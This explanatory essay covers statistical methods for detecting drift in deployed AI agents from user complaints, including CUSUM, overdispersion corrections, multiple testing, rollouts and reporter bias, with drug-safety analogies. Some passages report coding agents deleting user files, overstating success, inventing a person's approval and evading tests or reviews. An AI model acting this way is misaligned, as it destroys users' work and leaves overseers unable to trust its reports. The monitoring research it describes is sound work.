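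Similar losses can also have different causes. In 2025, Tibo's team found reports of Codex deleting a file and creating it again when an edit failed, so an interruption between the two steps could lose the file. In September 2026, another user in the *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* thread reported that everything in a friend's Documents folder had vanished on the day the friend installed Codex on a Mac. The friend had not used full access, and the session log contained no command to delete or move the folder. An engineer who assigned that report to the July bug because the symptom matched would probably investigate the wrong cause.

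OpenAI could act without knowing the exact rate. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes Sottiaux's plan to change the model's instructions, steer users toward safer permission settings and add safeguards to the harness. In August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it. OpenAI also fixed a problem that could turn on full access unintentionally, so some affected users may not have meant to grant it. If Codex records every deletion that the new check blocks, OpenAI can count the attempts directly, including those that users would never have reported.

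## Telling a real change from normal variation

The number of complaints about an agent rises and falls from day to day even if the agent never changes, so a deployer needs to know how large an increase is unusual. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats this as change-point detection, the statistical task of finding when a stream of data begins to behave differently. The deployer scores each interaction, for example by whether the user corrected the agent, learns how the score normally varies, and sets an alarm for lasting departures from that pattern.

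Suppose a deployer runs one million sessions a day and users give a thumbs-down in 0.5% of them, or 5,000. A fault then appears in 0.25% of sessions, or 2,500. Users give a thumbs-down in 5% of these sessions, ten times the usual rate, but this adds only about 112 to the daily total, an increase of 2.25%.

### Limits around the usual rate

A control chart is a plot of the daily rate with a line above and below it to mark the normal range. For a proportion, the usual limits are:

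**limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)**

*p* is the usual rate and *n* is the number of sessions that day. If every session has the same independent probability of a thumbs-down, the square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. In the example it is about 71 thumbs-downs, so the limits are roughly 4,788 and 5,212. A day would fall outside them by chance about once a year.

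The fault adds 1.6 standard deviations, which brings an average day to 5,112, well inside the limits. The count crosses the upper limit only when chance adds another 100, which happens on about 8% of days, so the deployer would wait 12 days on average for an alarm. A fault ten times as common would add 16 standard deviations and show up on the first day. Control charts are therefore good at catching large, sudden changes.

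### Adding up small increases

One slightly high day means little, but a week of them is much less likely to be chance. A control chart with only these limits treats each day separately and wastes that information. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

**S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)**

Each day, the deployer takes the new count *x_t*, subtracts the usual count *μ* and a small allowance *k*, and adds the result to the previous day's sum. If the new sum is negative, the deployer sets it to zero. An alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a threshold, *h*. On ordinary days the allowance pulls the sum back toward zero, but if the count stays more than *k* above *μ*, the sum keeps climbing. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting *k* to about half the increase the deployer wants to catch.

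With *k* = 53 and *h* = 265, a week might look like this, with the fault beginning on day 3:

| Day | Thumbs-downs | Count − 5,000 − 53 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,960 | −93 | 0 |
| 2 | 5,065 | +12 | 12 |
| 3 | 5,130 | +77 | 89 |
| 4 | 5,040 | −13 | 76 |
| 5 | 5,185 | +132 | 208 |
| 6 | 5,095 | +42 | 250 |
| 7 | 5,140 | +87 | 337 (alarm) |

Day 5 comes close to the control chart's upper limit of 5,212, but no single day crosses it. The CUSUM triggers an alarm on day 7, the fifth day of the fault.

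A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait for real ones. Tables from SAS, a statistics software company, show how the two trade off. The following figures are for an increase of 1.5 standard deviations, slightly smaller than the one in the example, and an allowance of 0.75:

| Threshold *h*, in standard deviations | Average days to a false alarm | Average days to detect the increase |
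|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 140 | 3.7 |
| 3.00 | 443 | 4.7 |
| 3.75 | 1,376 | 5.7 |
| 4.50 | 4,252 | 6.7 |

Each step up delays detection by one day but cuts false alarms by about two-thirds. By comparison, the control chart's upper limit gives a false alarm every 741 days and takes 15 days to detect the same increase.

*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) shows the same pattern more generally. As the threshold rises, the time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially, while the delay grows roughly in proportion. The paper also cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that a version of the CUSUM is optimal for the worst-case delay. The proof assumes exact knowledge of how the data behave before and after the change, which a deployer never has. If the increase is larger than expected, the CUSUM can be slower than a control chart, so many people run both. In *Time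 Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a CUSUM designed for small shifts takes 2.6 observations on average to catch a shift of three standard deviations, while a control chart takes 2.0.

### When ordinary days differ by more than chance

The example so far uses an underlying rate of exactly 0.5% every day. In practice, users may be more impatient on Mondays or attempt harder tasks before a deadline. Statisticians call the extra variation overdispersion. If the underlying rate varies by 5% from day to day, that alone gives a standard deviation of 250 thumbs-downs. Combined with the 71 from random variation, the total is √(71² + 250²), or about 260, so the fault's 112 extra thumbs-downs are only 0.4 standard deviations.

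A deployer that overlooked this and kept the old limits would get an alarm on about 42% of ordinary days. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives an example from emergency departments in England's National Health Service, which received roughly 280,000 patients a week. Over 20 weeks, the departments saw an average of 95.3% of patients within four hours of arrival. The ordinary formula sets limits only about 0.12 percentage points on either side of that average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them.

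The statistician David Laney proposed a correction that uses the variation actually seen between periods. It first expresses each period's distance from the average in ordinary standard deviations:

**z_i = (p_i − p) / σ_i, where σ_i = √(p(1 − p) / n_i)**

It then takes the average absolute difference between successive *z* values and divides it by 1.128. The result, *σ_z*, is the factor by which to widen the limits:

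**limits = p ± 3 × σ_i × σ_z**

For the emergency departments, *σ_z* is about 10.6, which widens the limits to roughly 1.3 points on either side, and all 20 weeks fall inside them. In the thumbs-down example, *σ_z* would be about 3.7. Laney notes that if the data vary only by chance, the corrected chart is the same as the ordinary one.

With the wider limits, a control chart would take more than six months on average to catch the fault. A CUSUM is faster. In the SAS tables, a CUSUM with about the same false-alarm rate as the control chart's upper limit takes 29 days to detect an increase of half a standard deviation, compared with about 160 days for the control chart. But these figures assume that each day's variation is independent of the day before. If a holiday or a popular new feature raises the rate for two weeks, the CUSUM will add up those increases too.

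Having more users hardly helps. With ten million sessions a day, the random variation shrinks to less than 0.5% of the count, but the 5% daily variation remains. The same fault would still shift the count by only about 0.45 standard deviations. To detect it, the deployer has to explain some of the daily variation or look at a part of the traffic where the fault is more common.

### Weekdays, launches and changing tasks

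*Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* recommends looking for the causes of overdispersion first and treating statistical corrections as a last resort. Corrections that widen the limits can hide real problems. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* describes an audit of 41 hospitals in which several were outliers before the correction for overdispersion, but there was one alert for worse-than-expected results afterwards. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, found evidence that systematic differences can remain among units inside the widened limits.

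The day of the week is among the easiest causes of variation to correct for. Suppose the thumbs-down rate is 0.51% from Monday to Friday and 0.475% at weekends, for an average of 0.5%. Comparing each day with the usual rate for that kind of day reduces the unexplained daily variation from 5% to 3.9%. Most of the variation remains, but the effect of the fault increases from 0.43 to 0.55 standard deviations.

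Launches are harder to account for because each is different. A new feature may attract beginners, prompt existing users to try unfamiliar tasks and change how many people notice the feedback buttons, all in the same week. Earlier launches can give the deployer a rough idea of how much a launch usually changes correction and complaint rates, though there may be only a few to compare.

A change in the mix of tasks can easily affect the thumbs-down rate more than a fault does. Suppose half of all sessions involve writing code, and 0.8% of those get a thumbs-down, compared with 0.2% of the rest. If coding grows to 55% of sessions, the overall rate rises from 0.50% to 0.53%. That is 300 extra thumbs-downs a day, more than twice as many as the fault adds, even though the agent is no worse at either kind of task.

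The deployer can correct for this by measuring the rate for each task separately and averaging the results with fixed weights, here half and half. The adjusted rate stays at 0.50% when coding's share of tasks grows, but it rises if the agent gets worse at coding. It will also rise if coding tasks become harder, unless the categories separate easy tasks from hard ones. The method can hide a fault if users respond by giving up on the affected task, because that looks like a change in what people want. The deployer should therefore track how often people attempt each task as well as how often they complain. If a language model assigns the categories, its errors can shift over time, as they can when it labels pushback.

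The deployer also has to decide which past period counts as normal. A fixed baseline goes out of date as the product grows, but one that keeps updating can hide a slow decline. If thumbs-downs rise by 1% a week, they increase by about two-thirds in a year. But a typical day is only about 2% above the average for the previous four weeks, well within the limits for a rate that varies by 5%. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) proves a version of this trade-off. Monitoring has to adapt if agents learn from a changing environment, but an adaptive chart can miss an agent that goes wrong slowly enough. Comparing the current rate with both last month and a fixed period a year ago would expose a slow rise, but the deployer would still have to work out whether the agent or its users had caused it.

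### Looking inside a slice

Faults often affect one part of the traffic, such as a software version or a server cluster. Suppose all 2,500 affected sessions are in a slice of 20,000, which normally gets 100 thumbs-downs a day. Random variation in that count has a standard deviation of 10, and the 5% daily variation has one of 5, which gives a combined standard deviation of about 11. The 112 extra thumbs-downs now put the count about 10 standard deviations above normal.

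| Where the deployer looks | Usual thumbs-downs | Standard deviation | Size of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions, chance variation only | 5,000 | 71 | 1.6 SD |
| All sessions, 5% daily variation | 5,000 | 260 | 0.4 SD |
| Affected slice, 5% daily variation | 100 | 11 | 10 SD |

The number of unhappy users is the same in every row. The slice excludes complaints from the other 980,000 sessions, which contain no information about the fault.

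Averages can hide drift in formal tests as well. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) deliberately caused drift in two small models by training them on harmful advice. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not change, even though the models clearly shifted in how they handled self-interest and human oversight.

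Kaplan also argues that anyone who reports no change should state how large a change the test could have missed. For the whole service, a fault has to add about 1,000 thumbs-downs on a given day to have an 80% chance of crossing the upper limit. To do that, it would have to affect about 22,000 sessions, or 2.2% of the total. Inside the slice, about 950 affected sessions would be enough. A flat chart for the whole service therefore rules out only quite widespread faults of this kind.

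### The cost of checking many slices

The deployer doesn't know which slice will have the problem, so it has to check many of them. If it tests 1,000 slices a day and investigates every one that is three standard deviations above normal, chance alone will produce an average of about 1.35 false alarms a day (1,000 × 0.00135). The average is the same if the slices overlap, as they do when each session belongs to a version, a region and an operating system, but the false alarms then tend to occur together.

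The figure of 0.00135 comes from a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small counts. If the deployer divides the traffic into 1,000 equal slices that don't overlap, each normally gets only five thumbs-downs a day. The upper limit is 11.7, and a slice reaches 12 or more by chance on about 0.55% of days. That makes more than five false alarms a day across all the slices instead of 1.35, so deployers should calculate exact probabilities for small slices.

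The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the acceptable number of false alarms among the slices. If the deployer will accept one false alarm every 100 days across all 1,000 slices, each slice can have one every 100,000 days, which requires a threshold of about 4.3 standard deviations. The fault in the example is well above that threshold, but a fault that added 45 thumbs-downs to the slice, or four standard deviations, would usually take more than a day to detect.

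The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict when several slices change at once. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged slices that are false alarms. The deployer ranks the slices by how unlikely their counts would be if nothing had changed. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the most unusual slice needs a probability below 0.0001, the next one below 0.0002, and so on. The deployer then finds the last slice that meets its threshold and flags it along with every slice above it. If a bad software version affects 50 overlapping slices, the 50th needs only a probability below 0.005, or about 2.6 standard deviations.

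Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if a deployer repeats the test every day until its first alarm and nothing ever changes, every slice in that first report will be a false detection. Raising the threshold only delays the false alarm. They therefore propose setting the error limit according to how long the deployer expects to monitor. To keep the false discovery rate to at most 10% over an expected 100 days, the deployer would set the limit at 0.1/100, or 0.001 per day. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that controlling the false discovery rate without allowing for monitoring time can require a threshold that keeps rising, which makes late changes very slow to detect.

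Deployers can also investigate a slice only when it exceeds three standard deviations on two days in a row. If the days are independent, the 1,000 slices then produce a false alarm about once every 550 days, and the fault would still trigger an alarm on its second day. In practice the days are not fully independent, because a large new customer with unusual tasks could keep a slice high for weeks.

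### One user, many ratings

A few users can also produce a large share of the complaints. The standard deviation of 71 assumes that the 5,000 thumbs-downs are independent. If they came from 1,250 people who each left four, the standard deviation would be 4 × √1,250, or about 141. The fault's effect would then fall from 1.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, even if the base rate never varied.

Small slices are especially easy for one user to skew. A developer who runs 40 sessions in a day and gives every one a thumbs-down raises the thumbs-down count in the slice of 20,000 sessions by 3.6 standard deviations. Those ratings might be the first sign of a serious fault, but they reflect only one person's experience.

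The deployer can count the users who gave at least one thumbs-down instead of counting every thumbs-down. The deployer can also resample whole users by drawing users at random from the data, with replacement, and adding up all their ratings. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the total varies. Kaplan resamples whole test questions in the same way, because each question appears in six paraphrases and a model tends to answer all six alike. Kaplan also cites an estimate that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

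Neither fix helps when users influence one another. If a popular post leads 1,000 users to complain about the same thing, their complaints are not independent observations, even though each comes from a different person.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong most of the time if real faults are rare. Suppose 5% of weeks contain a real regression, and a detector catches 80% of those but also raises an alarm in 10% of normal weeks. Out of 1,000 weeks, 50 contain a regression, and the detector catches 40. It also raises 95 false alarms in the other 950 weeks. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, or about 30%. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

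**P(regression | alarm) = P(regression) × sensitivity / [P(regression) × sensitivity + P(no regression) × false-alarm rate]**

Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are correct much more than catching every regression does. Perfect sensitivity raises that share only from 30% to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% raises it to 68%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the same reasoning to computer security. In its example, a network produces a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from intruders. Even if a detector catches all 20, about a third of its alarms are false if it also flags one in every 100,000 harmless records. If it flags one in every 1,000, about 98% are false. Axelsson expected that security staff would soon learn to ignore such a system. An engineer who gets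 1.35 false alarms every day could also learn to ignore them.

A very strict threshold can still produce mostly false alarms if the signal is weak. On the chart for the whole service, with 5% daily variation, an ordinary day has a 0.135% chance of crossing the upper limit, and a day with the fault has about a 0.5% chance. If 5% of days have the fault, only one alarm in six is real.

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) describes the same problem in website experiments. In one published test, 3 of 82 visitors responded to the old page and 12 of 75 to the new one. The p-value was 0.009, meaning that a gap at least this large would be very unlikely if the pages were equally good. But the test was so small that it had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that even if a third of such ideas worked, a significant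 result like this would have a 63% chance of being a false positive.

They suggest using a company's past experiments to estimate how often changes have a real effect. A deployer could use its history of releases and incidents to estimate how often regressions occur. If they occur in 20% of weeks with a major release, an alarm from the detector above is right 67% of the time in those weeks. If they occur in 1% of quiet weeks, it is right only 7% of the time. It therefore makes sense to respond faster to alarms in weeks with a major release.

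A second check can also help. If an alarm has a 30% chance of being real and an independent test with the same error rates agrees, the chance rises to 77%. The test has to use different evidence from the alarm, such as a search of the logs for the specific failure. Breaking down the same thumbs-downs another way wouldn't be independent, because an unusual day would affect both results.

### Comparing versions at the same time

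Comparing two versions of the agent over the same period is often the best way to separate a real change from the effects of weekdays, launches and changing tasks. A/B tests, staged rollouts and holdback groups all allow this comparison. In a staged rollout, the deployer gives the new version to a small share of users and gradually increases that share. A holdback group keeps the old version after everyone else has switched.

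Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, explain why the comparison works. If a holiday makes all users 5% more likely to complain, it affects both versions equally. When users are split evenly between two equally good versions, each new thumbs-down has a 50% chance of coming from either one, even if the daily rate changes.

If the new version contains the fault, about 50.6% of the thumbs-downs will come from that version. On a typical day, this is only 0.8 standard deviations above 50%, because half of the users are not exposed. After two weeks, the difference grows to about three standard deviations. A before-and-after comparison over the same two weeks would reach only 1.6, even if the deployer knew the old rate exactly, because the 5% daily variation wouldn't cancel out.

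A smaller rollout is safer for users but much less sensitive. If only 5% of users have the new version, the fault adds about six thumbs-downs a day to the usual 250. The increase would take around 75 days to reach three standard deviations, and most rollouts don't last that long. A group this small can quickly reveal a crash that affects every session, but not this fault, unless the deployer also looks at the right slice.

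People want to check a rollout every day, or even every minute. With an ordinary statistical test, stopping at the first significant result produces far more false alarms than the test's stated rate. Lindon and Malek's method allows continuous checking. After each complaint, the deployer updates the odds that the versions differ and stops the rollout if the odds reach 20 to 1. If the versions are equally good, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that Netflix used sequential tests to find bugs and performance problems in new software, with automatic rules for stopping a release.

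Before trusting a comparison, the deployer should check that the two groups are the intended size. If it splits a million users evenly at random, each group's size typically varies by about 500. A group of 498,000 is four standard deviations too small, so something has probably gone wrong in assigning or recording users. For example, if sessions that crash aren't logged, the new version could look better because its worst failures are missing. The deployer can also compare two random groups that use the same version, which Kaplan calls a null test. The difference should be close to zero. If repeated tests show differences more often than chance allows, the deployer has underestimated the normal variation.

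Even a well-run comparison of the old and new versions can't detect a fault that affects both equally, such as a server problem, because their complaint rates rise together and the gap stays the same. The deployer also needs to chart each version's complaint rate over time. It needs to compare servers as well, because a fault on a few machines can affect users of any version.

Comparisons between versions are less reliable when users choose which version they get. People who volunteer for early releases may be more experienced or more forgiving than other users, so their complaints can't represent everyone's. Random assignment fixes this, but the GPT-4o test showed that it doesn't make the feedback a better measure of quality.

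Some problems also appear only after the test ends. An agent might write code that works now but is hard to change three months later. Keeping a holdback group of users on the old version can help catch these problems, but the deployer has to keep supporting that version, and those users have to do without improvements. The groups can also affect each other. If two developers share a project, the one with the old agent may struggle with code that the new agent wrote, and a thumbs-down from that developer would wrongly count against the old version.

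## Who reports, and which failures go unreported

Some users complain far more readily than others, a difference the calculations so far have mostly ignored. Some failures are also much easier to notice. Reporter bias is the systematic difference between the users or failures that produce reports and those that don't.

A deployer can detect drift from biased reports without knowing the reporting rate, the share of failures that lead to a report, as long as that rate stays constant. If the rate changes, it can create a false trend or hide a real one.

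For complaint counts to track drift, each kind of user must report each kind of failure at a constant rate above zero. If beginners never report anything, a fault that affects only beginners adds nothing to the count.

### Which users complain

Heavy users will produce many of the complaints about a fault even if they are no quicker to complain than others. If a fault affects 5% of sessions at random, someone who runs 50 sessions a week has a 92% chance of meeting it that week, compared with about 10% for someone who runs two. Heavy users also remember how the agent handled similar work last week, which helps them notice a change.

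Skilled users are more likely to object when something goes wrong. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sampled about 1,000 ChatGPT conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025. They used one language model to rate how skillfully each user worked with the AI, and others to check for failures and for signs that the user had noticed them.

| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
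|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those with a clearly visible failure | 12% | 59% |
| Visible failures per 100 conversations | 3 | 38 |

The most fluent users had failures 2.7 times as often, probably in part because they attempted harder tasks, but they had visible failures about 13 times as often. Some of this gap is circular, because the model rated fluency from the same conversations, and questioning or refining the AI's answers counted as a sign of fluency. Users who objected were therefore more likely to get a high rating.

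At these rates, a change in the mix of users can easily look like drift. If the most fluent users' share of conversations grows from 10% to 20% and the least fluent users make up the rest, visible failures rise from 6.4 to 9.9 per 100 conversations, a 55% increase.

A single user can change the mix of conversations in a dataset. In spring 2025, many messages from a gaming group chat entered the collection that Potts and Sudhof sampled. They suspect that someone was using the free service to run an online bot, and estimate that it produced over 200,000 of the roughly 3.2 million conversations. The model gave most of these conversations its lowest fluency rating, which exaggerated the growth in unskilled users. When the researchers removed them, a smaller and noisier increase remained.

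Paying customers probably complain more than free users, because they have money at stake and often a support contract. People with strong feelings are also more likely to volunteer an opinion. On Steam, players who reviewed after being prompted were more positive than those who had volunteered. The size of that gap won't carry over to agents, because Steam reviewers are advising other buyers, while an agent's users are trying to finish a task. But a deployer should still expect volunteers and prompted users to give different answers.

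Some people may also try to manipulate the numbers. For the hypothetical deployer with 2,000 ratings a week, 80% of them positive, a fault affecting one session in 20 lowered the score to 78.5%. Forty fake thumbs-downs would have about the same effect. Ratings attached to real sessions are harder to fake than forum posts, since the deployer can check whether the account did any work and whether the log shows the failure.

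### What a reader poll can establish

In fall 2026, the technology site Android Authority covered complaints on Reddit that Google's Gemini was getting "dumber," then asked readers whether they felt it had gotten worse in recent months. The poll drew more than 1,200 votes (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*). Over 60% chose "worse," just under 20% said it hadn't gotten worse, 14.6% weren't sure, and 5.6% didn't use Gemini. Excluding nonusers, just under 65% thought it had gotten worse.

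The readers in Android Authority's poll chose to vote, so the result could be off by far more than the three percentage points or so that chance would typically cause in a random sample of 1,200 people. If only 20% of the readers who use Gemini thought it had gotten worse, but they were seven times as likely to vote as the others, they would cast 64% of the votes. Collecting more votes wouldn't fix this, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

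Over 700 votes in the poll agreed with the complaint, so it was more than a few people's opinion. In the comments, one reader estimated that Gemini's answers had become about five times less comprehensive. Google could check this by comparing answers to similar questions in the logs, where a change that large should be easy to find. Another reader complained partly that Claude was now far ahead, so for some voters "worse" may have meant that Gemini had fallen behind its competitors.

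Users can sincerely perceive a decline that measurements don't confirm. In one of Honeycutt and colleagues' experiments, participants thought a system was getting worse although its accuracy never changed. Codex users complained of slow tasks, but OpenAI could find no general slowdown. Gemini's users may still have been right about a decline, but the poll of their views included no test of the model, so it can't settle the question.

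### How publicity multiplies reports

Publicity can change the reporting of drug side effects. In 2017, New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers covered complaints about side effects in early 2018, and the country's largest television news program ran four stories between September and November. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, compared reports to the national monitoring center before and during the coverage.

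| Reports per month | Before any coverage | With television coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 6.0 | 79.3 |
| Suicidal thoughts (named on television) | 0.4 | 24.0 |
| Foggy brain (named) | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Brain zaps (named) | 0 | 7.0 |
| Dizziness (not named) | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| Irritability (not named) | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Withdrawal symptoms (not named) | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Reports increased thirteenfold, then fell back close to their old level after the coverage ended. The switch had happened the year before, so it can't explain why reports jumped in September. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects experience more of them or blame the medicine for symptoms they would have had anyway. Alternatively, some patients may have had real side effects all along and learned from television that they could report them.

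Reports of suicidal thoughts rose the most, but reports of dizziness rose as much as reports of brain zaps, even though the stories had mentioned brain zaps and not dizziness. A deployer therefore can't assume that a popular post about one symptom will affect only complaints about that symptom.

Dismissing every complaint that follows publicity would be just as wrong. In 2007, the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients in New Zealand. According to Medsafe's *The Eltroxin formulation change*, an analysis by the director of the monitoring center, 663 reports arrived between October 2007 and August 2008, 622 of them after newspapers and television covered the change in June 2008. The 41 that arrived before the coverage were already a reason to investigate, because there had been only 14 reports about the drug in the previous 34 years.

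The director concluded that there was a real issue. Patients described similar symptoms in their own words, with few phrases they might have picked up from the news. In 92 reports, patients got better after they stopped taking the new tablets, and in 30 the symptoms came back when they took them again. The patients knew which tablets they were taking, so this doesn't rule out the nocebo effect. MacKrill and colleagues cite the episode as an example of that effect. An engineer can run a better version of this test by giving the same request to the old and new agents and having people grade the results without knowing which agent produced them.

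When Eltroxin's composition changed in Israel in 2011, doctors and other health workers didn't know about it. Patients reported problems, but according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, the staff didn't connect them to the new tablets, and only some of the reports reached the health ministry. If a developer updates an agent without telling users, they could similarly miss the cause of new problems and blame their own prompts. Announcing the update makes the cause easier to identify, but it also encourages users to blame the update for unrelated problems.

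Warnings can also teach people to recognize a problem. French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after the issue received attention in 2001. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* suggests that such increases may reflect what health workers have learned, even if no more patients are getting sick.

These comparisons apply best to vague complaints, such as "the agent seems lazy", because users' expectations can influence what they perceive. They apply less well to reports of a deleted file. Publicity may lead more people to report a deletion, or to blame the agent for one it didn't cause, but the agent's log usually shows whether it ran the command.

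### Launches, expectations and harder tasks

Reports about a new drug often surge after launch and then decline, a pattern that *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* calls the Weber effect. If complaints about agents follow the same pattern, a deployer that sees them fall a month after a release may conclude that its fixes worked, when users have just stopped reporting the remaining problems.

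Users' expectations can change too. Someone who has just read that a new model can do a day's work by itself may complain about a mistake that seemed normal in the old one. This would fit Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finding that complaints in conversations became more common as chatbots improved, although other changes could also explain it.

People also give better agents harder work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. More valuable tasks aren't necessarily harder, but the work did change substantially over those seven months.

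An agent can improve at both easy and hard tasks and still fail more often if users start giving it more hard ones. Suppose it fails at 5% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and one task in five is hard. The overall failure rate is 8%. A new model cuts the two rates to 4% and 16%, and users respond by giving it more hard tasks, so that two in five are now hard. The overall rate rises to 8.8%. Users would be wrong to conclude from this real increase that the agent has become less capable.

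### How many failures go unreported

Under-reporting is easiest to measure by searching for every case and then checking how many had been reported to the system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that did this for drug side effects. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had never been reported to the system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

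That range makes it risky to estimate the number of failures by multiplying reports by a fixed factor. If a regulator receives 60 reports, the number of reactions would be about 330 if 82% go unreported, 1,000 at the median rate, and 3,000 if 98% go unreported.

Severe cases don't always get reported either. Five studies in general practice found that 80% of the more serious drug reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, however, 95% of serious reactions went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, and only 4% of these cases were reported to the national program. At one Australian center, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report.

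We can infer little from the 94% figure about how many failures agent users report. A doctor has to fill out a form about someone else's symptoms, while a user may only have to click a button. But a bad answer usually matters less than a side effect, so users may have less reason to report one. The wide variation in reporting from place to place, even for serious problems, probably does carry over to agents. A company whose IT department collects and forwards complaints could easily send ten times as many reports as another company with the same failures.

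### Failures that users don't notice

Many failures go unreported because nobody realizes anything went wrong. A busy doctor or an annoyed user who sees a problem at least has the chance to report it.

Potts and Sudhof found a failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 ChatGPT conversations discussed earlier. In 79% of those failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of the failure. Three language models tagged each conversation with signals, such as the user expressing frustration or the AI admitting a mistake. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, then used the combined tags to decide whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had given an overt sign of it.

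The most common patterns of unreported failure included an abrupt, unexplained end to the conversation, a plausible answer to the wrong question, and a confident mistake that the user accepted. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the result. In creative writing, answers more often missed the user's goal without the user or the AI pointing it out. Complaints about an agent that does both will probably give a better picture of its coding than of its writing.

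Opus and GPT-5.4 each made this final judgment on 10,000 test conversations and agreed 94% of the time. But both worked from the same tags, so their agreement doesn't show that a person reading the conversations would have reached the same conclusions. The 79% share of failures with no overt sign is also partly a result of the many single-question chats. In longer conversations the share was 50%, which is probably a better starting estimate for agents.

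Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. But the original users never saw the new answers, so they couldn't have objected to them. The test is good evidence that newer models fail less often on these prompts, but it can't show whether people have become better at noticing failures.

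*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the research group Transluce, measured how often agents overstated their success, whether or not the user objected. Language models read each session and compared the agent's claims with what it had done. The agent overstated its success in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. Most cases were minor, but 1.8% of sessions contained a severe one, such as claiming that an unfinished review had passed or inventing a person's approval.

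Users seem to object to only some of these misreports. Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer complained, and their figures for command-line sessions work out to about 1.4 misreports per 100 user turns. At 13 turns per session, that is roughly 18 per 100 sessions, about half of Transluce's rate. The comparison is very rough because the two studies define misreports differently and only partly share data.

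The rate also varied widely depending on whose sessions the models reviewed. In 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff, agents overstated their success only 5.7% of the time. Differences in projects, models and working habits could explain the gap. In a separate check for agents that evaded tests or reviews, one SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agent could violate.

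Even this method misses failures. Transluce found it hard to catch agents that misled by omission, and chose not to measure laziness because it was too difficult to prove that an agent had neglected to do something. Users' reactions didn't always help, since some people withdrew their complaints.

People may also be poor judges of behavior they are watching. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) asked 246 people to predict a chatbot's behavior from its system prompt on six scales, such as honest to sycophantic. Participants then chatted with it for 10 minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared the ratings with scores calculated from the model's internal activity.

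On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it for a standard assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a role-playing character. In a second session, participants who saw a display of the internal scores gave moderately more accurate ratings. Those without the display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behavior, but their accuracy didn't improve.

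Participants may still have judged the chatbot's text correctly. One called it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible score for empathy, and its replies did read as supportive, although the internal score was negative throughout. The study also used a small model and looked at changes within a single conversation, which may be a different task from noticing that an agent has changed since last month. Still, it suggests that close attention and growing confidence don't make users reliable at detecting drift.

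A fault can also escape notice because its effects are ordinary. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* looks back at rofecoxib, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks. Health records could have revealed the link in 2000 or 2001, about four years before voluntary reports did. Doctors had little reason to suspect the drug, because heart attacks have many causes and many of the patients were already at high risk. The researchers knew what to look for, so their search was easier than it would have been at the time.

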